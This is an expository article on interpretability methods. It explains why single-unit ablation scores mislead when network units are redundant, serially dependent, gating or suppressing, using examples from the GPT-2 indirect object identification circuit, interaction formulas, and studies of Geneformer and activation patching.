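# Why single-unit contributions mislead when units in a network interact

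## What a single-unit score measures

Researchers commonly measure how much one unit matters to a network, such as a brain, a set of genes or an artificial neural network, by removing it and scoring how much worse the network performs. This score misleads when units interact. If either of two units can do the same job, removing one leaves the other to do it, so both score zero even though removing both destroys the function.

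*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard example of this from the philosophy of causation to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a glass bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it, so a test that removes one rock at a time identifies neither as a cause. In the neural version, two neurons excite a third whose response flattens out near its maximum. Either input alone brings the third neuron close to that maximum, so silencing one changes little. Mueller cautions that, as of 2024, nobody had shown fully simultaneous redundancy of this kind in a large language model, and that the effects of units that promote the same output usually add up, so each has a measurable share. Researchers had, however, found backup units, whose contribution grows when another unit is missing.

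### Removing, holding and replacing a unit

A unit is any part of a network that a researcher can remove or alter separately: a neuron, an attention head in a language model, a learned feature, a gene, a brain region. Testing it requires a performance measure, such as points in a game, the share of right answers, or the probability that a language model assigns to the right word. Ablation removes the unit's normal contribution; neuroscientists speak of a lesion and geneticists of a knockout. If v(all) stands for the performance of the intact network and v(all but i) for its performance with unit i ablated, the single-unit effect of i is

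v(all) − v(all but i).

A large positive value means the network does much worse without the unit, and a negative value means it does better. The reference state is the condition of all the other units during the test. Here, those units are intact.

To ablate a unit in an artificial network, researchers replace its output with another value, which they can choose in several ways. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the unit's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the unit's output on another input. Zero is the easiest choice, but there is no special reason to consider it neutral. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) reports noisy results from zero ablation and suggests that later parts of the network may rely on a unit's average output as a constant. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) distinguishes the two methods precisely by splitting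 an attention head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A unit whose output never varies therefore scores zero under mean ablation, however much the network depends on that constant output.

A unit's ablation score depends partly on the value substituted for the unit's output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate deletion, which is the loss of the information the unit carried, from spoofing, which is the harm done when the inserted value gives the rest of the network false or incoherent information. To keep spoofing low, they searched for the constant that hurts performance least. On a sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, the median component's loss with that constant was 11.1%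 of its loss under zero ablation and 33.0% of its loss under mean ablation. Most of the zero-ablation loss for a typical component therefore came from inserting the zero. The substitute mattered less in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). When the five heads most important for school mathematics were ablated in Llama-3.1-8B, the mathematics score fell by 40.6 under zero ablation and by 36.3 under mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between data samples. The two findings are compatible because those heads were picked for their large effects, so the substitute is less likely to account for most of the damage than it is for a median component.

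Clamping holds a unit at a chosen value, on or off, regardless of its inputs. Ablation only switches units off. Mueller also recommends injecting a high activation into an inactive unit, because a redundant unit may produce the behaviour when switched on even if silencing it has no effect.

Activation patching replaces a unit's activity on one input with its activity on another and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in", saves one unit's activity, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activity in place and checks how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. The patch alters only what differs between the two prompts, so a unit that registers only that the sentence is in English will score zero, even if the model could not answer without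 it. Patching from a corrupted input into a normal run tests whether the unit's normal activity is necessary, while patching from the normal input into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient, and the two tests can give different results. Researchers also use the term loosely. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), for example, treats activation patching as one type of ablation and uses the name interchangeably with resample ablation.

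### Three questions, one number

Researchers often use a single-unit effect to answer three separate questions: what happens if they remove the unit, what the unit computes, and how much of the whole result to attribute to it.

A single-unit score can only show effects that the performance measure detects. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on arithmetic, where its accuracy was 0.0%, and on copying a word from a repeated sequence, where its accuracy was 99.5%. No ablation can lower a score of zero, so every head looks irrelevant to arithmetic. On the copying task, an ablation can make the model less confident without changing the word it picks, which leaves accuracy the same. Huang scored heads by the log probability of the right answer, which could still rise or fall on both tasks.

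A single-unit score doesn't establish what the unit computes. Removing Huang's five top-ranked copying heads one at a time lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 on held-out examples, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads, so the heads matter for copying. Huang also tested whether removing them hurt copying more than arithmetic. The difference from random heads was suggestive in the first run (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger one (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and they may do something the model needs for any kind of text. The same problem arises in a microprocessor, even though engineers know completely how it works. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) recounts an experiment in which Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and found some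 whose loss stopped particular video games from booting. Those transistors carry out simple operations that the games need and aren't specific to any game.

Interaction does the most harm when single-unit scores are used to assign credit, because shares of credit should sum to the whole. Suppose a function is worth 100 points. If either of two units can supply it alone, removing one loses nothing, so each scores 0. If both units must work, removing either loses the whole function, so each scores 100. The scores sum to 0 in the first case and 200 in the second, although the two units together produce 100 points in both. Fakhar and Hilgetag found a similar problem in a small network that they had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. Silencing the neuron labelled 0 hardly changed the game score. They then silenced neurons in many combinations and ranked them by Shapley value, and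 neuron 0 came first. A unit's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the units could be added to the network.

### Attention heads and the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it carries a vector of numbers called the residual stream. The model's layers update this vector in turn. Each layer contains several attention heads and a block of ordinary neurons called the multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head draws information from some of the earlier tokens (it "attends" to them) and adds the result to the current token's residual stream, which all heads share. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a logit, or raw score, for every possible next token.

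The heads' outputs add, but their effects on the answer do not necessarily add. Later heads take the sum as input, so removing an early head changes what they do. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, also point to the normalisation step, which rescales the whole stream, and to later parts that compensate for missing ones. They conclude that the effect of removing A frequently depends on whether B is present.

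Even removing exactly one head takes some care. GPT-2 multiplies the outputs of all the heads in a layer by a shared matrix before adding them to the residual stream. Huang found existing code that zeroed a slice of the result after this multiplication, which removed part of every head's output. Its scores barely correlated with those from the correct procedure (r = 0.057), and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

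### The indirect object identification task

Much of the evidence on interacting heads comes from one task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

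A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced these steps to a circuit, a subset of units that together perform the task. The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
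| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same repetition by another route, using the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated subject ("S"), John |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names as name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to |
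| Backup name movers | 8 | Contribute little normally, and more when the name movers are missing |

The circuit dates from 2022, and GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use both. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task because the right answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and there is an existing circuit to compare with. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason more relevant to interaction, which is that Wang and colleagues ablated sets of heads as well as single ones. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, and they found the backup heads by searching for what was now producing the answer. Later studies that rank heads one at a time don't include this step.

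Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the circuit as the closest approximation to ground truth in a realistic language model, but it leaves out something the model uses. Its 26 heads on their own reach 87% of the full model's logit difference, and Wang and colleagues found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

### Four relations that distort the score

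When the effects of two units add, the joint effect of ablating both equals the sum of their single-unit effects, so the single-unit scores are enough to predict it. The interaction is the difference between the joint effect and that sum. Redundancy, serial dependence, gating and suppression each distort single-unit scores differently.

**Redundancy** means that either of two units can do the work, so removing both hurts performance more than the two separate removals added together. It makes single-unit scores too low. The MLPs in GPT-2 small may be an example. Wang and colleagues found that the model still did the IOI task well when they knocked out any one MLP after the first layer, but could not do it when they knocked out all of them. They did not investigate why, and many small losses could also add up to a large one. Redundancy is unequal when one unit is a backup for another. The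 backup scores low while the main unit is working, and the main unit's score shrinks because the backup compensates when the main unit is removed. This compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which it restored about 0.7 of the missing contribution, leaving about 0.3 for an ablation to detect.

In **serial dependence**, one unit needs the other. Losing both does less harm than the two single losses added together, because breaking a chain in two places does little more harm than breaking it in one. Each score correctly measures the effect of losing that unit, but adding the scores counts the same loss twice. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads depend on the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads for information about the repeated name. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of these heads, and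 in every case losing both did less harm than the two single losses added together.

A gate is a unit whose state decides whether other units affect the output at all. A modulator, the graded case, changes the size or sign of their effects. **Gating** inflates the gate's score, because removing an open gate also removes the effects of the units it controls. It lowers the scores of the controlled units, which are zero on any input for which the gate is shut. Command neurons in evolved artificial agents, whose state selects which of several behaviours the network produces, raise the same difficulty. The S-inhibition heads are modulators that direct the name movers. When Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output with output that pointed to the wrong name, the intact name movers copied "John", and the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16.

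A unit performs **suppression** when it pushes the output against the correct answer or against what other units write. Removing a suppressor improves performance, so its score is negative, but the unit may still be useful. Its score may be negative only in the intact network. For example, one of the two negative name movers begins to help once the name movers are gone. The score may also be negative only on the chosen task. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being overconfident, which would help on text where its first guess is wrong. Suppressors also distort the assessment of other units. A circuit that omits them along with half of the helpful heads can appear to recover the model's full performance, and Heimersheim and Nanda list this among the unsolved problems of circuit analysis.

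## How to calculate what pairs and triplets add

A network of three units, G, A and B, is enough to show how researchers calculate interactions and how the results can mislead. Suppose that G is necessary and that A and B are interchangeable, so the network scores 1 if G and at least one of A and B are intact, and 0 otherwise.

| Units intact | Units ablated | Performance | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
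| G, A, B | none | 1 | 0 |
| G, A | B | 1 | 0 |
| G, B | A | 1 | 0 |
| A, B | G | 0 | 1 |
| G | A, B | 0 | 1 |
| A | G, B | 0 | 1 |
| B | G, A | 0 | 1 |
| none | G, A, B | 0 | 1 |

Ablating one unit at a time gives a loss of 1 for G and 0 for each worker, as if G did everything. Switching on one unit at a time, with the other two off, gives a performance of 0 for all three, as if none of them did anything. Both sets of measurements are correct. Ablation shows which units the intact network needs, and switching on single units shows which can perform the task alone.

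### Counting losses from the intact network

Let L(i) be the loss from ablating unit i, and L(ij) the loss from ablating i and j together. The pair interaction is

I(ij) = L(ij) − L(i) − L(j).

The same number is also the change in one unit's loss once the other unit is gone, because L(ij) − L(j) is the loss from ablating i when j is already off. It doesn't matter which of the two units goes first. For the example:

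- A–B: 1 − 0 − 0 = +1
- G–A: 1 − 1 − 0 = 0
- G–B: 1 − 1 − 0 = 0

The triplet interaction is the part of the three-unit loss that remains after subtracting the single losses and the pair interactions. Written in terms of losses alone, it is

I(ijk) = L(ijk) − L(ij) − L(ik) − L(jk) + L(i) + L(j) + L(k).

For G, A and B, the triplet interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = −1. The single losses and the pair interactions each add up to 1, so adding the triplet interaction gives the total loss, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

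Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that, for any number of units, the joint loss equals the single losses plus one interaction for every subset of two or more. The signs alternate with the size of the subset. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) covers a related case, in which the units are parts of a network's input. It notes that only these alternating signs make the terms add up to the output no matter which parts the researcher masks.

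A triplet interaction is easier to interpret as the change in a pair interaction when the third unit is turned off. With G intact, the A–B interaction is +1. With G off, turning off A or B causes no further loss, so the A–B interaction is 0, a change of −1. The result is the same if we start with G and A, whose interaction is 0 while B is intact. With B off, the network needs both G and A, so turning off either one or both causes a loss of 1. Their interaction is therefore 1 − (1 + 1) = −1, which is again a change of −1.

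Pair interactions alone don't show that A and B depend on the gate, G. The G–A and G–B interactions are both zero, as they would be for unrelated units, because A and B are redundant. Removing A causes no loss while G is on, since B takes over, and no further loss while G is off, since the task has already failed. A researcher who stopped at pairs would naturally conclude that A and B back each other up while G works independently. The error shows up in the total, because the single losses and pair interactions add up to 2, although the total loss can't exceed 1. It also shows up when the G–A test is repeated with B ablated, which changes the interaction from 0 to −1, so it is worth retesting other pairs with one member of a redundant pair switched off.

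The same formula works when each "unit" is a group. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues treated the 26 heads of the IOI circuit as one group and the other 118 heads as another. Ablating the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, ablating the other heads lowered it by 1.44, and ablating everything lowered it by only 3.68. The interaction is therefore 3.68 − (4.75 + 1.44), or about −2.5. This outweighs the 1.44 loss from ablating the other heads alone, so once the circuit is ablated, ablating them too raises the logit difference by 1.08 instead of lowering it.

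A positive interaction usually indicates redundancy and a negative one serial dependence, but this reading assumes that both units help. Head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) is one of the two negative name movers in the IOI circuit. Ablating it improves the logit difference by 1.25, so its loss is −1.25. With the S-inhibition head 8.6 already ablated, its loss is only −0.62. The interaction is +0.63 because head 10.7 does less harm without head 8.6, even though neither head can replace the other. Interpreting the sign of an interaction therefore also requires the signs of the single losses.

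### Building up from the empty network

Now start with all three units off and measure what each addition gains. If v(ij) is the performance with only i and j on, the pair interaction in gains is

v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(none).

The triplet interaction again subtracts everything that the smaller sets account for:

v(ijk) − v(ij) − v(ik) − v(jk) + v(i) + v(j) + v(k) − v(none).

| Term | Losses from the intact network | Gains from the empty network |
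|---|---|---|
| G | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| A–B | +1 | 0 |
| G–A | 0 | +1 |
| G–B | 0 | +1 |
| G–A–B | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

This time the pairwise interactions reveal the gate but not the redundancy. G with either worker achieves 1, and no unit achieves anything alone, so G–A and G–B each have an interaction of 1. A and B have an interaction of 0 because they achieve nothing without G, separately or together. The pairwise interactions add up to 2, but the full network achieves only 1, so the triplet's interaction is −1, and only this term shows that A and B are interchangeable.

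The two counts differ because a pair's interaction depends on its background, the state of the remaining units. Here, the remaining unit is on in the count from the intact network and off in the count from the empty one. A and B can replace each other only when G is on, so their relation appears as a pair interaction in the first count. G and A need each other only when B is off, so theirs appears as a pair interaction in the second. A relation that the background hides at the pair level appears in the triplet.

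The starting point also affects the sign, as a network of only two units shows.

| Relation | Single losses | Pair interaction in losses | Single gains | Pair interaction in gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit suffices | 0 and 0 | +1 | 1 and 1 | −1 |
| Both units are needed | 1 and 1 | −1 | 0 and 0 | +1 |

A pair interaction can be calculated from losses, which are subtracted from full performance, or from gains, which are added to zero performance. Both calculations use the same four measurements. Against the same background, they give pair interactions opposite signs but triplet interactions the same sign. A positive pair interaction therefore can't be interpreted until the researcher states whether it was calculated from losses or gains.

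*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) gives both formulas for parts of a network's input. It calls the terms counted from the fully masked input AND interactions, and those counted from the unmasked input OR interactions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) shows that swapping the masked and unmasked states turns an OR interaction into a kind of AND interaction. Whether a relation counts as AND or OR therefore depends partly on which state the researcher treats as "on".

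Pair tests can miss redundancy too. If any one of three workers is enough, ablating one or two of them doesn't reduce performance, so all the single losses and pair interactions from the intact network are 0 and the triplet is +1. Counting from the empty network reveals these workers because each achieves 1 alone. When every unit is needed, each shows up as a single loss from the intact network, but counting from the empty network shows nothing until the last unit is on. Running both counts covers both cases, unless the empty network performs so poorly that adding one unit makes no measurable difference.

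### When redundancy and synergy cancel

In a larger network, each pair has many possible backgrounds. With ten units, there are 256, because each of the other eight can be on or off. Researchers often average the pair interaction in gains over these backgrounds to get one signed score, much as a Shapley value averages a single unit's contribution. They read a positive score as synergy, meaning the units gain more together than separately, and a negative score as redundancy.

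An average can hide positive and negative interactions that cancel out. Suppose the rule in the example is changed so that any two of the three units are enough. When the third unit is off, A and B are both needed, and their interaction is +1. When it is on, either A or B is enough, and their interaction is −1. The average is 0, the same as if A and B did not interact.

To avoid this cancellation, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, keep the extremes instead of the average. They measure how much a unit gains the network against every background and note three values: the lowest gain, the gain when the unit is on alone, and the highest gain. They then define

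- unique part = lowest gain
- redundant part = gain alone − lowest gain
- synergistic part = highest gain − gain alone.

The three parts add up to the highest gain. The unique part is the unit's lowest gain in any background, so it is negative if switching the unit on ever makes performance worse.

Each pair gets a synergy score, which is the largest positive interaction in gains over all backgrounds, and a redundancy score, which is the size of the largest negative one. When any two of three units are enough, every pair has a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 1, so the positive and negative interactions don't cancel. In the original G–A–B network, A–B has a redundancy of 1 and no synergy, while G–A and G–B each have a synergy of 1 and no redundancy. The pair scores recover both relations because they consider both states of the third unit.

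The single-unit scores are less informative in this example. G, A and B all have a unique part of 0, a redundant part of 0 and a synergistic part of 1, so these scores don't distinguish the gate from the workers. A's redundant part is 0 even though B can replace A completely. The redundant part measures how far A's contribution falls below what A gains alone, and A gains nothing alone, so a redundant part of 0 doesn't show that a unit is irreplaceable.

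Aghilar and colleagues adapted their method from Hi-Fi, which *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) introduced to measure how well some variables predict another. The original version trains a new predictor for each set of variables, so it measures what a model could learn from them. Their 2026 version masks parts of an existing network without retraining it, so it measures what the network already uses. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) compares Hi-Fi with other ways of dividing the information that two sources carry about a target. Of all the divisions without negative parts, Hi-Fi gives the smallest redundancy and synergy and the largest unique parts. This result is about information, so it doesn't necessarily hold for scores based on a network's performance.

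The case against a single signed score rests on a theorem about three binary inputs whose output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing two of the inputs still gives only an even chance of guessing the output, so only the full triplet is informative. Aghilar and colleagues prove that some standard pair scores are exactly 0 for every pair in this case. Others divide the triplet's effect among the pairs and give +1/4 or −1/4, depending only on whether the output is 1 or 0. Their own method gives each input a synergistic part of 1/2 and nothing else.

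The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. In the proof, the ordinary signed triplet interaction is +1/2 or −1/2, so signed numbers capture the effect if the researcher calculates the triplet as well as the pairs. Aghilar and colleagues say that the result is not a universal impossibility. Their decomposition also has a limitation, because a synergistic part of 1/2 doesn't show whether an input needs one partner or two.

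### Ten attention heads

Aghilar and colleagues tried the decomposition on ten heads of the IOI circuit, chosen to cover five of its seven roles. They measured the logit difference for all 1,024 combinations of intact and ablated heads, replacing each ablated head's output with its average over 30 corrupted sentences. They repeated this for five samples of 30 test sentences. In the table, "alone" is the gain in logit difference from restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated, and the highest gain is the largest from restoring that head across all combinations of the other nine.

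| Head | Role | Alone | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 | 0.534 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 | 0.191 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 | 0.783 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.222 | 0.135 | 0.087 | 0.430 | 0.652 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.457 | 0.366 | 0.091 | 0.673 | 1.130 |
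| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 | 1.815 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.422 | 0.274 | 0.148 | 0.848 | 1.270 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 | 1.508 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.320 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.796 | 1.116 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 | 0.441 |

Heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11 have the three lowest scores when restored alone, so a researcher who restored one head at a time would probably discard them. Yet each raises the logit difference by at least 0.44 against some other background. Two of them are name movers, which probably score low because the S-inhibition heads that steer them are off in this test. Aghilar and colleagues call all three nearly invisible to single-unit patching, which fits 9.9 and 4.11 better than 10.0. Head 10.0 would look harmful rather than irrelevant, because its score of −0.235 is negative and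 about as large in magnitude as head 7.3's 0.222.

The "alone" score differs from the single-unit effect, which is measured by removing one head from an intact network. It has the same weakness as switching on G, A or B alone, because a head that needs a partner scores zero.

Head 9.6 is the reverse case. It never raises the logit difference by more than 0.191, and lowers it by 1.214 against one background. Aghilar and colleagues attribute this to the head's known role as a backup, but their table lists it as a name mover, as did Wang and colleagues when they mapped the circuit. The negative value is consistent across the five samples, so the measurement is better supported than the backup explanation.

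The induction head and the S-inhibition heads have the most synergy of any pair, averaging 0.383, with a redundancy of 0.003. This is consistent with the negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503, that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found for such pairs. When one head needs the other, their interaction is negative if measured in losses and positive if measured in gains. The duplicate-token head and the induction head are the most redundant pair, with a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy, as expected, since both detect the repeated name.

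A signed score, which subtracts redundancy from synergy, can be close to zero even when neither term is. Between the induction head and the name movers, synergy averages 0.201 and redundancy averages 0.203, so the average signed score is −0.002. Because these are averages over three pairs, some of the cancellation may be between pairs rather than within them.

The sizes of these pair scores are less reliable than the general pattern. Each is a maximum over 256 backgrounds, so a single unusual combination can determine it, and measurement noise tends to increase it. The paper also contradicts itself. It gives 0.193 as the largest difference between synergy and redundancy for any pair, but the four pairs of the induction head with an S-inhibition head average 0.380. It also states that heads with the same role are mainly redundant, as predicted, but in the ten-head test synergy exceeds redundancy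 among the name movers (0.272 against 0.165) and among the S-inhibition heads (0.200 against 0.039).

When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to all 26 heads of the circuit, redundancy was slightly larger in both groups. Head 8.6 alone had gained 0.467 in the ten-head test, but it gained only 0.017 when all 26 heads were ablated at the start. Its synergistic part rose from 1.348 to 2.568. A unit's solo contribution therefore depends on which units the researcher chose to switch off.

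### Triplets in a model of single cells

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ran the full set of ablations for eight triplets in Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million individual cells. The units were features learned by a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each layer's activity as a small number of active features from a large dictionary.

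Each triplet contained one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. In seven triplets, the three features had labels from the same biological process (vesicle transport, cell division or metabolism). The eighth combined DNA damage response with cell division. Kendiukhov ablated each feature alone, each pair and all three together, using 200 cells from a human leukaemia cell line per condition, and measured how the activity of features in layer 17 changed. Each effect was the difference in average activity divided by its spread, so it measured a change inside the model, not a loss of performance on a task.

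Kendiukhov divided the size of the joint effect by the sum of the sizes of the single effects. A ratio of 1 means that the effects add. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), an earlier study of the same model, reported a median ratio of 0.74 for 20 pairs. Within the seven same-process triplets, the pairs averaged 0.75 and the triplets 0.594. The mixed triplet had a ratio of 0.556. Across 5,000 combinations of one triplet and one affected feature in layer 17, the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 4,703, about equal to it in 290 and larger in 7.

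Kendiukhov uses "redundancy" for a joint effect below the sum of the individual effects and "synergy" for one above it. These words have the opposite meaning here, because the study measures ablation effects relative to the intact network. A joint effect below the sum indicates serial dependence, which is plausible in this case because the three features come from successive depths of the model. Overlap between features could also explain it, for example if the affected feature can change only by a limited amount.

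The difference in wording affects one of the study's conclusions. Kendiukhov finds almost no joint effects above the sum of the single effects, and infers that the model has no logic gates that need several features at once. But if an outcome needed all three features, ablating any one of them would remove it completely, and so would ablating all three. The joint effect would then be 1/3 of the sum, so low ratios are compatible with such gates. The results do count against backup in these triplets.

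Kendiukhov also concludes that redundancy deepens from pairs to triplets, because the ratio falls from about 0.75 to 0.59. Pair interactions alone would lower the ratio at least as much. Suppose each feature has an effect of 1 in the same direction. A pair ratio of 0.75 means each pair has a joint effect of 1.5, so the pair interaction is −0.5. Without any triplet interaction, ablating all three features would have an effect of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, a ratio of 0.50. The measured ratio of 0.594 corresponds to an effect of about 1.78, so the triplet interaction would be about +0.28. On these assumptions, the triplet interaction partly offsets the overlap between pairs instead of adding to it. The paper defines the signed triplet interaction with the same formula as above, but presents its results as ratios.

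A ratio can also fail because it uses the sizes of effects and ignores their direction. If one feature raises a target by 1 and another lowers it by 1, ablating both changes nothing and the ratio is 0, although the effects add perfectly. In the G–A–B network, the +1 of the workers and the −1 of the triplet cancel, so the three-unit ratio is 1/(1 + 0 + 0) = 1, which suggests no interaction. The seven ablations contain enough information to separate these cases, but it is lost in the ratio.

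Kendiukhov also measured how much the third feature added after the first two were removed. The median ranged from 0.006 to 0.184 across triplets, which suggests that the third feature had little left to add. Kendiukhov measured this in only one order, with C last, and the result could have been different with another feature last.

Kendiukhov acknowledges that eight triplets in one model are a small sample. Seven of them consist of features picked because their labels match. Such features are likely to overlap or feed one another, so the results don't show how unrelated features combine. The one mixed triplet accounts for four of the seven cases in which the joint effect exceeded the sum. Choosing features by label also excludes some of the most influential ones. Kendiukhov traced the effects of all 4,065 active features in layer 5, and 8 of the 20 with the most downstream connections had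 no biological label.

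## How the state of the rest of the network changes a unit's score

A single unit's score, like the interaction of a pair, depends on the background, meaning the state of the rest of the network. In language models, the background usually comes from either a clean input, on which the model gives the right answer, or a corrupted input, a variant that no longer leads to that answer. In activation patching, noising puts a unit's corrupted activity into the clean run and measures how far performance falls, while denoising puts its clean activity into the corrupted run and measures how far performance recovers. Both swap the same two values of the same unit, so only the background differs.

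### What each test finds

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two imaginary circuits. In both, units A and B feed unit C, and only C connects to the output. C needs clean activity from both A and B in the AND circuit, but from at least one of them in the OR circuit.

| Circuit | Test | Patching A | Patching B | Patching C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Noising | Breaks the answer | Breaks the answer | Breaks the answer |
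| AND | Denoising | No effect | No effect | Restores the answer |
| OR | Noising | No effect | No effect | Breaks the answer |
| OR | Denoising | Restores the answer | Restores the answer | Restores the answer |

In the AND circuit, noising finds every unit but denoising finds only C, so denoising misses units that need each other. The results are reversed in the OR circuit, so noising misses units that can replace each other.

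Counting losses from an intact network and gains from an empty one gave a similar split for G, A and B. Denoising differs from starting with an empty network because a restored activity includes the results of earlier processing. For example, C's saved activity reflects clean A and B, so restoring C works even while A and B are still corrupted.

Heimersheim and Nanda give a second imaginary example, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and the representations of both words, while denoising finds only the neuron. A successful denoising test therefore doesn't show that the restored unit computed the result, since the unit may only pass on a result that earlier units computed.

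Trained networks show both kinds of disagreement. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a transformer with a subtask called copy-last. Restoring the clean inputs to its second attention layer brought accuracy on the subtask back to the clean level. That layer can therefore perform the subtask, but it isn't necessary, because the first attention layer has already written the answer into the residual stream. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Ablating one head in the first layer changed the result by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as ablating any other head in any layer, but restoring that head had its largest effect in a different layer. For the model's other two heads, ablation and restoration had their largest effects in the same late layers.

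### Four runs and one extra term

Vaidvanathan and colleagues express the gap between the two scores as an interaction. Let a be the clean input and a′ the corrupted one. Let M(a) and M(a′) be the unit's activity on each, and let Y be the model's performance, such as the logit difference. Four runs of the model are enough:

- Y(a): the clean input, with nothing changed
- Y(a, M(a′)): the clean input, with the unit's activity taken from the corrupted run
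- Y(a′, M(a)): the corrupted input, with the unit's activity taken from the clean run
- Y(a′): the corrupted input, with nothing changed.

The noising score is the loss on the clean input:

N = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)).

The denoising score is the gain on the corrupted input:

D = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).

Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction term:

INT = N − D = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′).

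Therefore N = D + INT. In the AND circuit, the four runs for unit A score 1, 0, 0 and 0, so N is 1, D is 0 and INT is +1. In the OR circuit they score 1, 1, 1 and 0, so N is 0, D is 1 and INT is −1.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues call N the natural indirect effect and D the pure indirect effect, two terms from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Authors use these names differently, so a reader comparing papers should check the formula. For example, Judea Pearl's original 2001 definition of the natural indirect effect is what Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect.

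The equation N = D + INT is true by definition, but it is informative because INT has the same form as a pair interaction in gains. The pair consists of the unit and its bypass, meaning everything that reaches later layers without going through the unit. INT is positive if the unit contributes more when its bypass carries clean information, and negative if it contributes less.

In a transformer, the residual stream gives every head and MLP a bypass. At the point where a head writes to the stream, the stream holds r + h. Here h is the head's own output, and r is everything else, namely what earlier layers wrote plus the output of the other heads in the same layer. Let r′ and h′ be the same quantities on the corrupted input, and let Ψ stand for all the later computation that turns the stream into a performance score. Then

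N = Ψ(r + h) − Ψ(r + h′)

D = Ψ(r′ + h) − Ψ(r′ + h′).

Both scores measure the effect of changing the head's output from h′ to h, but with the rest of the network in different states. The scores generally differ because attention, MLPs and normalisation are nonlinear, so the later layers respond differently to the same change in each state. Patching the entire stream at once would remove the bypass and make N and D both equal the full difference between the clean and corrupted runs, but the test would no longer show which component caused that difference.

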